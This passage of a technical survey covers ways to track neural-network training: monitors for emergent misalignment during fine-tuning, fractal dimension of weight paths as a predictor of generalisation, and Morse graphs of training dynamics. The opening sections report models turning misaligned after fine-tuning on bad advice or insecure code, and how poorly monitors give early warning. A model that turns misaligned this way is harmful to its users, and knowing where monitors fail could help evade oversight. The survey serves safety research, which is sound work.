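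Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, using risky financial advice. They reproduced the misalignment but did not find a reliable internal sign of it. The adapter's direction turned sharply near step 200 in the first training phase, but the turn did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. When they then trained the model on good advice and again on bad advice, the direction fluctuated throughout, whether the model was getting better or worse. This casts doubt on the turn as a general warning sign, though the result comes from one model and mostly from one dataset. The measure is also sensitive to noise, because a vector that changes direction randomly gives a cosine near 0, much as a real turn does.

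Arnold and Lörch (2025) studied the transition through the model's behaviour, using order parameters written in plain English. In physics, an order parameter is a quantity that distinguishes one phase of matter from another, as magnetisation distinguishes a magnet from unmagnetised iron. Their order parameters describe how a model's answers have changed. Schreiber and Goldstein report that, in this analysis, alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and deteriorated last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. A summary that responds to change in general will therefore respond mainly to changes other than misalignment during such a run.

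Truong reports that Arnold and Lörch also found an internal signal that preceded the behavioural transition, with the gradient norm (how steeply the loss slopes at the current weights) peaking substantially earlier. Truong treats this peak as an early-warning signal, which would work only if the peak were absent, or at least different, during harmless training. Rao and colleagues found no clear spike in the gradient norm apart from one near step 200 that they consider spurious, though the norm was generally lower during training on good advice.

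### Whether internal change comes first

Nanda and colleagues found that the internal structure behind grokking formed thousands of epochs before the test loss fell. Fine-tuning may give much less warning, because it can strengthen or suppress existing features instead of building new ones.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues provide the best direct evidence on timing in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026). For each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found directions in activation space for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Each direction was the difference between the original model's average activations under instructions that encouraged the trait and under instructions that discouraged it. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, they measured how far the average activation on 115 neutral prompts had moved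 along each direction. A regression model trained on other datasets then predicted the rate of misaligned answers from these seven measurements.

The monitor detected misalignment well. On 468 checkpoints from three new datasets, it missed 1.8% of the checkpoints where more than 6% of answers were misaligned, and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the others. But it gave almost no advance notice. Of the 24 runs that became misaligned, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps. This is partly because Nghiem and colleagues trained the monitor to estimate the current rate of misalignment, not a future one.

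Nghiem and colleagues' results also suggest why one measure of change is not enough. In two of the models, harmless training on mathematics moved the activations in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. Two runs of a Llama model moved equally far along the main direction of change, yet one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%; the full set of seven numbers distinguished them. When all the weights were fine-tuned instead of using LoRA, the distance levelled off by step 10 and stopped tracking how misaligned the model was. The early topological peak could have the same weakness.

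Behaviour can also change long before the representations do. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each symbol can expand in several equivalent ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of these expansions. The models quickly stopped producing the missing expansions, but still represented them as equivalent to the others and used them to predict what came next. This internal knowledge faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

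The time needed to suppress the behaviour was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the time needed to lose the representation was proportional to 1/η². Luo and colleagues explain the second result by accumulated noise. After t steps, a model moves a distance of about ηt if the steps are in a consistent direction, but only about η√t if they are random. The time needed to move a fixed distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. Luo and colleagues found a similar separation when they trained a model on two languages and fine-tuned it on one.

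A topological summary of those representations could easily miss the change in behaviour, because the relevant relationships between inputs had barely changed. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports a similar result for a model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The model's first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but over 13 checkpoints there was no detectable change in how well a simple classifier could identify errors from its activations. The same method did detect a change at the output. However, the gain in accuracy was small, and the classifier tested for only one kind of internal information.

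Different behaviours also change at different times. Schreiber and Goldstein found that, on average, models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. They dated its appearance by statistical significance, so misalignment could have begun rising slowly before then. *Emergent Misalignment*, a study of every checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, found that false statements increased early in medical fine-tuning, before malicious behaviour did. Whether an internal signal is early therefore depends on which behaviour it is meant to predict.

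### The missing topological study

No one appears to have published a topological study of emergent misalignment. The closest work, *TopoAlign* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026), compares representations during ordinary fine-tuning. It uses mapper graphs, which group nearby points into overlapping clusters and link the clusters that share points. Comparing the graphs of BERT, an older language model, after two and six epochs of fine-tuning showed groups of words splitting and merging. *TopoAlign* is designed to help people explore such changes, and the paper does not test whether they coincide with a transition in behaviour.

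Malhotra and colleagues' results suggest that an early peak in topological velocity would be a poor warning sign of misalignment, since it appeared even when they trained models to be harmless. A later or more specific change might be a better sign, but finding one would require comparing closely matched harmful and harmless runs. Rao and colleagues show how easily such a comparison can mislead. Their misaligned model at first seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good advice and then to resist becoming misaligned again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once they matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

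## Measuring the dimension of the whole weight path

Other researchers treat a whole training run as a point cloud in which each point is the complete weight vector at one step. They estimate the cloud's dimension and use it to predict the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data.

Classical learning theory bounds the gap by considering every model that a network could represent. For networks with millions of weights, the resulting bound is too loose to be useful. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) describes a newer approach that considers only the part of weight space that training visits. If that part is small or simple, there are fewer ways for results on the training data to be misleading.

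### Fractal dimension

One way to measure the dimension of a set is to count how many balls of radius δ are needed to cover it as δ shrinks. Halving δ doubles the count for a smooth curve and quadruples it for a flat patch. If the count grows like δ^(−d), the set has box dimension d, which need not be a whole number.

Stochastic gradient descent can produce such a set even with one weight, w, and two training examples, whose losses are w²/2 and (w − 1)²/2. With a learning rate of 2/3 and one random example per step, each step moves w two-thirds of the way towards 0 or 1, so w never settles. If w starts between 0 and 1, the first step puts it in the bottom or top third of that interval, the second puts it in the bottom or top third of one of those thirds, and so on. Cutting the radius to a third therefore only doubles the number of balls needed to cover the set, and the dimension is log 2/log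 3, or about 0.63.

### From lifetimes to a slope

The H0 lifetimes of a point cloud are the edge lengths of its minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that joins all the points. Let E_α be the sum of these lengths, each raised to the power α. The persistent homology dimension of a set is the threshold α above which E_α stays below a fixed limit, however many points we sample from the set. For bounded sets in Euclidean space, it equals the box dimension.

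To estimate it, researchers look at how E_α grows with the number of sampled points, n. In a set of dimension d, the typical gap between neighbours shrinks like n^(−1/d). The tree has n − 1 edges, so E_α grows roughly like n × n^(−α/d), which is n^(1 − α/d). Plotting log E_α against log n then gives a line of slope m = 1 − α/d, and

d = α/(1 − m).

For example, suppose α = 1 and the lifetimes of 200 randomly chosen points add up to 50, while those of 1,600 points add up to 200. The number of points has grown eightfold and the sum fourfold, so the slope is log 4/log 8 = 2/3 and the dimension is 3. Doubling every distance would double both sums and leave the slope unchanged. At higher dimensions, the estimate becomes very sensitive to the slope. A slope of 0.90 gives a dimension of 10, and 0.92 gives 12.5.

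The power α also has to be smaller than the true dimension. With α = 1, the sum in the one-weight example cannot exceed 1, so the line flattens and the estimate is 1 instead of 0.63.

### The bound and the first correlations

Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, linked this dimension to the generalisation gap. They prove that for a large enough number N of training examples, with probability at least 1 − γ, the largest gap anywhere on the path is at most

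2B √([(d + 1) log²(NL²) + log(7M/γ)]/N).

The bound comes from covering the path with small balls. If the loss changes slowly with the weights, the gap at the centre of a ball is close to the gap everywhere in it. For any one fixed model, the chance of a large gap shrinks exponentially with N. Adding up this chance over all the balls gives a bound that depends on the logarithm of the number of balls, and this logarithm is proportional to d. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound therefore grows like √(d/N).

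The theorem assumes that the loss lies between 0 and B, that it changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that the path stays in a bounded region. It also assumes that the constant M limits how strongly the path's location depends on the training data. This last assumption is the hardest to check, because the data determine where the path goes. The theory also treats training as a continuous path, but a real run is a finite list of points, which has dimension 0. Even where the bound holds, it gives only an upper limit on the gap, so a run with a lower dimension can still have a larger gap.

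Birdal and colleagues tested the link between the dimension and the gap on image classifiers, using only the last 200 weight vectors of each run, or the last 1,000 for AlexNet, an older image network. For AlexNet on photographs in 100 classes, they report Kendall correlations of 0.933, 0.357 and 0.733 at three batch sizes. Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs of runs that fall in the same order on both quantities, minus the share that fall in opposite orders. The results were encouraging in 2021, but the runs differed in learning rate, which could have affected both the dimension and the gap.

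### Confounding by the learning rate

Six invented runs show how this could happen.

| Learning rate | Run | Dimension | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | A | 6.0 | 10% |
| 0.01 | B | 6.4 | 9% |
| 0.05 | C | 4.0 | 7% |
| 0.05 | D | 4.4 | 6% |
| 0.10 | E | 2.0 | 4% |
| 0.10 | F | 2.4 | 3% |

Of the 15 possible pairs of runs, 12 have the same order by dimension as by gap and three have the opposite order, so Kendall's coefficient is 0.6. But the three reversed pairs are exactly those that share a learning rate, so choosing the run with the lower dimension from any of them would mean choosing the one with the larger gap. A higher learning rate lowers both quantities, and the dimension adds no useful information beyond the learning rate.

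In *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024), Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues looked for this problem in real networks. They trained each network with every combination of six learning rates and six batch sizes until it converged, then recorded 5,000 more steps. They computed the dimension using both Euclidean distance and a loss-based distance, which averages the difference between two models' losses over the training examples. The table gives Spearman rank correlations between the dimension and the generalisation gap for three of their five experiments.

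| Network and data | Euclidean dimension | Loss-based dimension | Length of final weight vector | Learning rate ÷ batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 layers, house prices | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 7 layers, handwritten digits | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, photographs | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

On both image tasks, the ratio of learning rate to batch size ranked the gaps more accurately than either dimension, although a researcher knows this ratio before training starts. The length of the final weight vector did equally well, but its correlation with the gap was positive for house prices and negative for images, so it isn't a dependable measure either.

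Tan and colleagues then fixed the batch size and removed the part of each quantity that the learning rate could predict. After this adjustment, the Euclidean dimension showed no significant correlation in well over half of the 24 combinations of network, data and batch size. The loss-based dimension kept a significant correlation more often, which they take as a sign that it may be the better measure. But on house prices, seven of its eight significant correlations were negative, the opposite of what the theory suggests. A separate test for any remaining dependence, linear or not, mostly found none for handwritten digits but found some for house prices. Confounding by the learning rate therefore explains much of the original correlation, though probably not all of it.

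### Poor starting points and double descent

In a second test, which did not involve the learning rate, Tan and colleagues trained networks on random labels until they had memorised them, then used the resulting weights as the starting point for training on the correct labels. Such networks generalise poorly. In two of the image experiments, both dimensions were lower for these networks than for normally initialised ones, even though their generalisation gaps were larger. With AlexNet, both dimensions were correctly higher for the networks that generalised poorly. Tan and colleagues could not find a pattern that explained when the measure fails.

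Another experiment varied the width of a convolutional network. As the network got wider, test accuracy rose, fell and then rose again, a pattern called double descent. The generalisation gap changed in only one direction over the same range of widths. The Euclidean dimension followed the double descent in test accuracy rather than the gap it was supposed to predict. This may reflect a real link between the path's geometry and how well a network converges, but the result comes from three random seeds for each width.

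These failures don't contradict the theorem, which gives only an upper bound. The bound also includes a term for the dependence between the path and the data, and Tan and colleagues suspect that this term may outweigh the dimension in some experiments.

### Newer measures of the path

Continuous theory doesn't match finite training runs, so Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, prove bounds that hold for any finite number of steps. They replace the dimension with either the lifetime sum E_α itself or positive magnitude, a variant of magnitude, which measures the effective number of distinct points. For example, two points at distance r have a magnitude of 2/(1 + e^(−r)), which rises from 1 when they coincide towards 2 when they are far apart. Both measures correlated strongly with the generalization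 gap in vision transformers and graph networks. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports similarly strong correlations for image generators. Unlike the dimension, the lifetime sum depends on scale, so the learning rate can affect it directly through the size of the steps.

The bounds of Andreeva and colleagues still contain a term for the dependence between path and data, which nobody can compute for ordinary optimisers. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Tuci, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) makes the bound computable by replacing this term with a stability term, which measures how much the losses along the path change when some training examples are swapped for others. In one vision transformer, the true gap was about 7% and the estimated bound was 68%. In two other settings, the estimated bound was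 above 100% and so gave no guarantee. To save computation, these estimates use the number of training steps in place of the lifetime sum, so they are not evidence that topology tightens the bound.

Birdal and Şimşekli, two of the researchers behind the original dimension, have since also reported failures. In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026), written with Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, they found that neither version of the dimension captured generalisation in a small network trained on handwritten digits, and that lifetime sums correlated only weakly with the generalisation gap. The dimension of the last 5,000 steps did well in a larger network, and the results were mixed in GPT-2, an early language model.

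They propose a "sharpness dimension" instead, calculated from the curvature of the loss around a single checkpoint. In a direction with curvature h, one step of gradient descent multiplies a small displacement by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. The logarithm of this factor's absolute value is positive if the step stretches displacements and negative if it shrinks them. The sharpness dimension is the number of these logarithms that can be added, from the largest down, before the total becomes negative, plus a fraction equal to the total so far divided by the absolute value of the next logarithm. For logarithms of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.5, the first two add up to 0.4 and the third would make the total negative, so the dimension is 2 + 0.4/0.5 = 2.8.

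The new measure tracked the gap more consistently than the older ones, but this result does little to rule out confounding. The learning rate appears in the measure's formula, and the comparisons again use grids of learning rates and batch sizes. Tuci and colleagues also report a "granulated" Kendall coefficient, which averages the coefficients obtained by varying one setting at a time. This prevents batch size from distorting a comparison of learning rates, but the learning rate can still drive both the measure and the gap. In the six invented runs, taking one run at each learning rate gives a perfect coefficient of 1. A better test would compare many random seeds at identical settings and include badly initialised networks.

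Distance in weight space is a poor guide to behaviour, so *Semantic Space Search Trajectory Networks* (2026) proposes following the path of a network's predictions instead. The idea that these paths reveal more about generalisation than weight paths do is still a hypothesis.

### Why one number cannot date a change

Andreeva and colleagues point out that these calculations treat the path as a set, with no information about time. Shuffling or reversing the steps of a run therefore leaves the dimension and the lifetime sum unchanged. Most of the measurements also begin only when training has nearly or fully converged, when a change such as grokking may already be over. Including the earlier steps would not solve the problem, because the box dimension of two sets combined is the larger of their two dimensions. A run that spends its first half on a set of dimension 2 and its second half on one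 of dimension 5 has dimension 5, as does the same run in reverse.

Outside topology, *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Yang, 2025) derives an equation for how the generalization gap changes during training. One term describes how models trained on slightly different datasets draw together, and another describes how the differences in their data push them apart. The equation gives a curve over time, which a topological measure would also need to provide.

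The obvious way to track the dimension during training is to compute it over a sliding window, for example steps 1 to 500, then steps 51 to 550, and so on. Each window needs enough points to fit a slope, and the weights have to be recorded at nearly every step, which is practical mainly for small networks and low-rank adapters. Neighbouring windows share most of their points, so several high values in a row may come from a single unusual stretch. The window's length also limits how precisely a researcher can date a change.

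The curve would also be hard to interpret. A model moving steadily in one direction traces a nearly straight line, with a dimension of about 1. A random walk in many dimensions gives about 2, so it is a useful null model. An increase from 1 to 2 could mean only that the model has changed from descending steadily to jittering randomly, as tends to happen in any run that converges.

Two experiments come close to this design. Birdal and colleagues computed the dimension over a window of recent steps, such as the latest 50, but used it as a training penalty, not to detect changes. The penalty improved test accuracy in a small image network, most clearly at learning rates where the network otherwise trained badly.

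In the other experiment, from *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci and colleagues measured several quantities, including lifetime sums and the sharpness dimension, at 100 evenly spaced checkpoints while small networks learned addition modulo 97. In one run, the sharpness dimension rose while test accuracy was improving slowly, fell sharply when the network grokked, and rose again once accuracy reached 100%. It therefore marked the change as it happened but gave no early warning. The other measures, including the lifetime sum, fell throughout the run, so their correlation with the generalisation gap is weak evidence about when grokking occurs.

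## Building a Morse graph of a training process

A Morse graph shows the recurrent sets of the training map and which of these sets can lead to others, regardless of the path a particular run takes.

### Recurrent parts and one-way movement

Charles Conley showed in the 1970s that the dynamics of any continuous map that sends a closed, bounded region into itself split into recurrent parts and one-way movement between them. A state is recurrent if the system can return to it when an arbitrarily small error is allowed at each step. From any other state, some quantity keeps falling, so the system cannot return. Under gradient descent with a small learning rate, the loss is such a quantity, and the recurrent states are the points where its gradient is zero. At a large learning rate the loss can rise, but some other quantity still falls.

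The recurrent parts usually cannot be found exactly. *Rigorously Characterizing Dynamics with Machine Learning* (Gameiro, Gelb and Mischaikow, 2025) gives an example of a map with two resting points. An arbitrarily small change to the map can remove one of these points or add a third, so measurements with any error cannot determine how many there are. A Morse graph avoids this problem by working at a fixed, coarse resolution.

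### The algorithm

1. Divide the region of interest into cells.
2. For each cell, find bounds on its image, the set of points to which the map sends it. Draw an arrow to every cell that the image can touch.
3. Find the strongly connected components. These are the largest groups of cells in which a path of arrows leads from every cell to every other.
4. Keep the components that contain at least one arrow, including an arrow from a cell to itself. These are the nodes of the Morse graph.
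5. Order the nodes by reachability, so that one node leads to another if a path of arrows does.

The graph of cells in step 2 is an outer approximation of the map if each cell's image lies strictly inside the cells its arrows point to. Such a graph includes every movement between cells that happens, and possibly some that never do. So if no path of arrows leads from one cell to another, no run can go from the first to the second.

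In *A Homological Approach to Dynamics*, Kalies, Mischaikow and Vandervorst (2026) obtain this guarantee with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges of numbers and so bounds the image of the whole cell. Testing a few points in each cell is not enough, because the points between them may go elsewhere. They applied the method to a two-variable population model with 2²³ cells, about 8.4 million. Step 3 is fast even at that size, but the number of cells grows exponentially with dimension. At five cells per weight, the 83-weight iris classifier would need about 10⁵⁸ cells. Applications therefore work in a few dimensions. For example, *Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space* (2026) uses a learned compression of the state.

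### One weight and five cells

Take a single weight w with loss (w² − 1)²/4, a quarter of the loss in the first section's example. The slope is w³ − w, so at a learning rate of 0.3 one training step sends w to

f(w) = 1.3w − 0.3w³.

Five cells of width 0.6, numbered from left to right, cover the range from −1.5 to 1.5. The table shows the images of cells 3 to 5 for one training step and for seven steps treated as a single map. The images of cells 1 and 2 mirror those of cells 5 and 4, respectively.

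| Cell | Image after one step | Arrows to | Image after seven steps | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (−0.3 to 0.3) | −0.382 to 0.382 | 2, 3, 4 | −0.948 to 0.948 | all five |
| 4 (0.3 to 0.9) | 0.382 to 0.951 | 4, 5 | 0.948 to 1.000 | 5 |
| 5 (0.9 to 1.5) | 0.938 to 1.042 | 5 | within 0.001 of 1 | 5 |

With one step per map, every cell has an arrow to itself, so the Morse graph has five nodes. Cells 2 and 4 should not be among them. Every run that enters cell 4 soon leaves it for cell 5, but the cell still has an arrow to itself because one step is too short to move every point in it past its right edge.

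The slowest point of cell 4 starts at 0.3. After six steps it is at 0.895, still just inside the cell, and after seven it is at 0.948, outside it. With seven steps, cells 2 and 4 therefore lose their arrows to themselves, and three nodes remain. Cell 3 contains the unstable resting point at 0 and leads to two attractors, in cells 1 and 5.

Narrower cells alone would not have solved the problem. Near 0, one step moves a point by only about 30% of its distance from 0. A cell that begins within about three cell widths of 0 therefore overlaps its own image, however narrow the cells are. Taking more steps per map helps because each point moves farther.

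### The Conley index

The Conley index is an algebraic label for a node. Let R be the set of cells the node can reach, including its own, and let S be the cells of R outside the node. Computing the index starts with the homology of R relative to S, which counts components, loops and higher-dimensional holes in R but treats anything inside S as zero.

For the attractor in cell 5, R is the interval from 0.9 to 1.5 and S is empty. The interval has one component and no loops, so the homology has one generator (an independent feature) in degree 0 and none in higher degrees.

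For the unstable node, R is the whole range and S consists of two pieces, from −1.5 to −0.3 and from 0.3 to 1.5. R's only component contains points of S, so it counts as zero. The segment from −0.3 to 0.3 has both end points in S, so its boundary also counts as zero and the segment behaves like a closed loop. R has no two-dimensional piece that fills this loop. The homology therefore has one generator, in degree 1. For an ordinary resting point, the generator's degree is the number of independent directions in which runs move away from the point.

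The same calculation identifies the false nodes of the one-step graph. For cell 4, R runs from 0.3 to 1.5 and S from 0.9 to 1.5. The segment from 0.3 to 0.9 has only one end in S, so it doesn't form a loop. The relative homology is zero in every degree, and the index is trivial.

A nontrivial index proves that the node contains a real recurrent set, which the arrows alone cannot prove. Gameiro and colleagues point out that false nodes always have a trivial index, so a trivial index is a reason to suspect a node. But a real recurrent set can also have a trivial index, as one of the resting points in their two-point example does. An arbitrarily small change to the map can remove that point.

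The index also records how the map acts on the generators, which distinguishes staying in one region from cycling through several. The attractor in cell 5 is a single region that the map sends into itself, and its index is the polynomial z − 1. In the population model, Kalies and colleagues found an attracting node made of three separate regions that the system visits in turn, with index z³ − 1. They conclude from this that the model has a cycle of period three at every parameter setting in the range they studied.

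### Why small errors do not matter

Of the images in the seven-step table, cell 4's comes closest to a cell boundary. It begins at 0.948, and cell 5 begins at 0.9. Any continuous map that differs from the seven-step map by less than 0.048 therefore has the same outer approximation, Morse graph and indices. Gameiro and colleagues prove more generally that, for any chosen Morse decomposition of a continuous map, there is a margin of error within which every recurrent set with a nontrivial index survives and keeps its index.

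A researcher who knows the error can account for it by widening every image by that amount. With an error of 0.2, cells 4 and 5 can reach each other and merge into one attractor, as do cells 1 and 2. The graph still has one unstable node leading to two attractors, with less precise locations, and this holds for errors up to almost 0.5. In general, widening the images keeps the graph correct but makes it coarser. If each image covers the whole region, the graph has a single node, which would be correct for any system and is therefore uninformative.

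The theorem does not give the size of the margin. Here it can be read off the table because the formula for the map is known. Researchers who have only a surrogate map fitted to data do not know the margin, and they cannot be certain of the surrogate's largest error. Gameiro and colleagues suggest trusting features that persist as more data come in, but leave a quantitative version of this to future work.

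### How a change of regime would appear

A run can change regime while the map and its graph stay the same. For example, a run that starts at 0.01 spends 13 steps in the middle cell, while the loss falls only from 0.25 to 0.21. By step 20 it has followed an arrow from the unstable node to an attractor, and it is in cell 5 with a loss of 0.003. Runs can linger near an unstable node and then leave quickly, which produces a plateau followed by a drop on the loss curve. Almost no run ends at such a node. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) calls a resting point Milnor stable if the starting points that lead to it fill a positive volume. Within this range, only 0 itself leads to 0, so 0 is not Milnor stable.

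Grokking could be a movement of this kind, since the training settings stay fixed throughout. No one appears to have published a Morse graph of a grokking network to test this.

No path of arrows leads out of the attractor at cell 5, so a run that arrives there can reach the other attractor, at cell 1, only if noise or an intervention pushes it. Such a crossing may not change the network's behaviour. For example, if the network multiplies its input by w², the weights −1 and 1 give exactly the same outputs.

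The graph can change when the training data change. Suppose fine-tuning on new data adds w/2 to the loss. The map becomes 1.3w − 0.3w³ − 0.15. The valley near 1 disappears and the only resting point is near −1.19, so a model that had settled at 1 moves away.

Repeating the calculation with the same five cells and seven steps gives two nodes, with cell 4 leading to cell 1. Cell 1 contains the new attractor. Cell 4 has a trivial index and contains no recurrent set, but it marks a slow stretch of the run. The slope almost vanishes around 0.58, and a model that starts at 1 takes 13 steps to cross the cell. Anyone who counted nodes without checking their indices could mistake this stretch for a regime in which training might settle.

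Changing the learning rate can also change the graph. At a rate of 1.2, this loss gives the same map as the first section's example at 0.3, with a two-step cycle between about 0.73 and 1.14. With fine enough cells, the graph has five nodes. Three are the unstable points −1, 0 and 1, and the other two are attracting cycles, each with index z² − 1. On the five coarse cells with one step per map, everything merges into a single node because the image of cell 5 now stretches from −0.75 to 1.11.

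Researchers therefore have to keep the resolution fixed when they compare graphs. At the same parameter setting of the population model, Kalies and colleagues found five recurrent sets with 2²³ cells and six with 2²⁵. The number of training steps per map also matters, as the one-step and seven-step graphs showed.

In an early application to neural networks, *Extracting Global Dynamics of Loss Landscape in Deep Learning Models*, Eslami, Eramian and colleagues (2021) followed two weights of an iris classifier, using a map from the initial weights to the weights after a set number of epochs. When they increased the number of epochs, the Morse graph went from one node to two. This could be an effect of taking more steps per map. For a similar result on handwritten digits, they themselves suggest that the extra epochs gave a more refined picture of the dynamics.

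### Following a graph through a series of changes

When data or settings change gradually, a researcher gets a series of graphs and needs to know which node in one corresponds to which node in the next. Dey, Mrozek and Slechta (2021), in *Persistence of Conley-Morse Graphs in Combinatorial Dynamical Systems*, address this with zigzag persistence. (A Conley-Morse graph is a Morse graph with each node labelled by its Conley index.)

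Dey, Mrozek and Slechta track the indices and the arrows separately. For the indices, they represent each recurrent set by a pair of regions like R and S above. To link a set in one system to a set in the next, they intersect the two R regions and the two S regions, then use zigzag persistence to find which generators survive the passage through this intersection. If the regions are chosen arbitrarily, the intersection may not define a Conley index, so they choose all the pairs inside one fixed region and by stricter rules, which guarantee that it does.

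The method follows only sequences of nodes in which each node's set overlaps the next, since a generator cannot persist through an empty intersection. Trying every possible sequence would be impractical, because ten graphs with three nodes each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences.

For the arrows, they build an intermediate graph between each pair of neighbouring systems. This graph keeps a node only if the node lies inside a recurrent set of both systems, and an arrow only if, in both systems, the route between the two recurrent sets it connects avoids all others. Zigzag persistence then records how the components and loops of the graph itself appear and disappear.

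The final output is a barcode, where each bar shows how long one generator lasts. In the fine-tuning example, the bar for the left-hand attractor would run the full length of the barcode. The bars for the right-hand attractor (degree 0) and the unstable point (degree 1) would end together, when that attractor and the unstable point collide and vanish.

Noise can end bars that should continue. If a recurrent set is a thin ring that shifts slightly, the old and new rings may overlap only in a few fragments, so the loop's bar ends. Dey, Mrozek and Slechta fix this by thickening the regions before intersecting them. The thickness is another setting the researcher has to choose.

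A later method tracks which attractor survives. Dey, Lipiński and Soriano-Trigueros (2025), in *Conley-Morse persistence barcode*, compare two one-dimensional systems that have the same kinds of resting points at every parameter value. Both begin with one attractor, gain a second along with an unstable point between them, and end with one attractor again. The Morse graphs are the same whether the old attractor or the new one disappears, but the barcodes differ. A model in the old attractor would have to move only if that attractor disappeared.

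Neither method applies directly to ordinary training, because both model continuous motion, in which a state passes only between adjoining pieces of the space. A training step can jump between pieces that don't adjoin. For example, the two-step cycle at a learning rate of 1.2 has no counterpart in continuous motion along a line. Dey, Mrozek and Slechta also say they were fortunate that the recurrent sets in their discretised examples matched those of the original equations, and they give no general conditions for such a match.

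### Random minibatches

With random minibatches, each batch has its own map, so training no longer follows a single one. Part of the guarantee still holds if the researcher draws an arrow to every cell that any batch could reach. Every run then follows the arrows, whatever order the batches come in, and a run that enters an attracting node cannot leave it. Kalies and colleagues use the same construction to build one graph that is valid for a range of parameter settings. The Conley index is less useful with minibatches. The researcher can still use it to prove that each batch's map has a resting point in a node, but those resting points differ, and the run need not settle at any of them.

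Suppose each batch adds its own tilt, cw, to the one-weight loss, with c between −C and C. At a learning rate of 0.3, the tilt moves the weight by up to 0.3C per step. Without the tilt, a step moves a weight between 0 and 1 towards the valley at 1 by 0.3(w − w³), which reaches its maximum of 0.115 at w = 0.58. If C is below 0.385, the tilt is too weak to carry a run past that point, so the two attractors remain separate. If C is larger, a long enough series of batches with strong tilts towards the other valley can carry a run there, and the worst-case graph has a single node.

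The threshold of 0.385 is also the tilt at which one of the two valleys disappears from a batch's own loss. In this example, the guarantee therefore holds as long as every batch's loss has both valleys. Real data may not meet this condition easily, because a few unusual examples may fall into the same batch. The worst-case graph can also be misleading, because the series of batches needed for a crossing may be so improbable that it would never occur in any run.

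Ignoring improbable batches gives a finer graph, but the guarantee weakens with each training step. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of falling outside the bounds, the chance of at least one doing so in 100,000 steps is about 10%. Kalies and colleagues obtain a different kind of guarantee, at 95%, for a map estimated from eight yearly population counts. It expresses uncertainty about one fixed map and assumes that the counts contain no noise.

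Another option is to keep the probabilities and see how the graph changes as the threshold varies. Woukeng (2026), in *Graph Multivector Persistence*, starts from a table of connection strengths between states, which could be the probabilities of moving from one cell to another, and includes only connections stronger than a threshold. As the threshold falls, more connections are included and recurrent sets merge. A persistence diagram records the thresholds at which each set appears and is absorbed.

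In Woukeng's three-state example, the link strengths are 0.8 from state 1 to 2, 0.7 from 2 to 3, 0.6 from 3 to 2 and 0.5 from 2 to 1, with weaker links between 1 and 3. At a threshold of 0.6, no state can return to itself through another. States 2 and 3 merge just below 0.6, and state 1 joins them just below 0.5.

Woukeng proves that changing every strength by at most ε moves the points of the diagram by at most ε. This bound is useful for estimated probabilities, which have a standard error of up to 0.05 when they come from 100 observed moves. But each diagram describes one fixed table as the threshold varies. Detecting a change during training would require building a new table for each stage and comparing the diagrams. The paper reports no experiments.

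The labels are also easy to misread. At a threshold of 0.6, the unused link between states 1 and 3 becomes a recurrent set of its own, with the same degree-1 index as the unstable point at w = 0. Woukeng interprets this as a directed loop, although no loop passes through that link at this threshold. In a table with many states and few strong connections, most of the sets in the diagram could be unused links of this kind.

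## Morse graphs for systems with many dimensions

A Morse graph is built from cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ten cells per axis give 100 cells in two dimensions and ten billion in ten. A small language model has around a billion weights, so nobody can divide its full weight space into cells. Researchers have instead fitted the cells to the system, kept only a few of the weights, or compressed the whole state into two or three numbers.

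### Fitting the cells to the system

In *Data-Driven Identification of Attractors Using Machine Learning*, Gameiro, Gelb and colleagues (2025) use a neural network to define the cells. They start a system from many points, run it until it has nearly settled, and use H0 persistence to group the end points into clusters. Each cluster stands for one attractor, and each starting point gets the label of the cluster it leads to. They then train a small network to predict the label from the starting point. The network's function is made of linear pieces, and the boundaries between the pieces cut the space into slanted boxes, which become the cells.

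In a five-dimensional system with two attractors, a regular grid needed 161,051 cells and the learned grid needed about 2,850. But the number of cells still grows exponentially with the dimension n, at roughly 5ⁿ instead of 11ⁿ, so the method cannot handle even the iris classifier, which has 83 weights.

Learned cells also need a lot of data. In five dimensions, the researchers used 800,000 labelled starting points, which they could label without running the system because they already knew the basins. The share of trained networks that gave the correct Conley indices fell from 40% in two dimensions to 4% in five. They also warn that a network can score well while missing an attractor that few starting points lead to. One of their test systems had an attractor that fewer than 4% of the points led to.

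### Two weights of a small classifier

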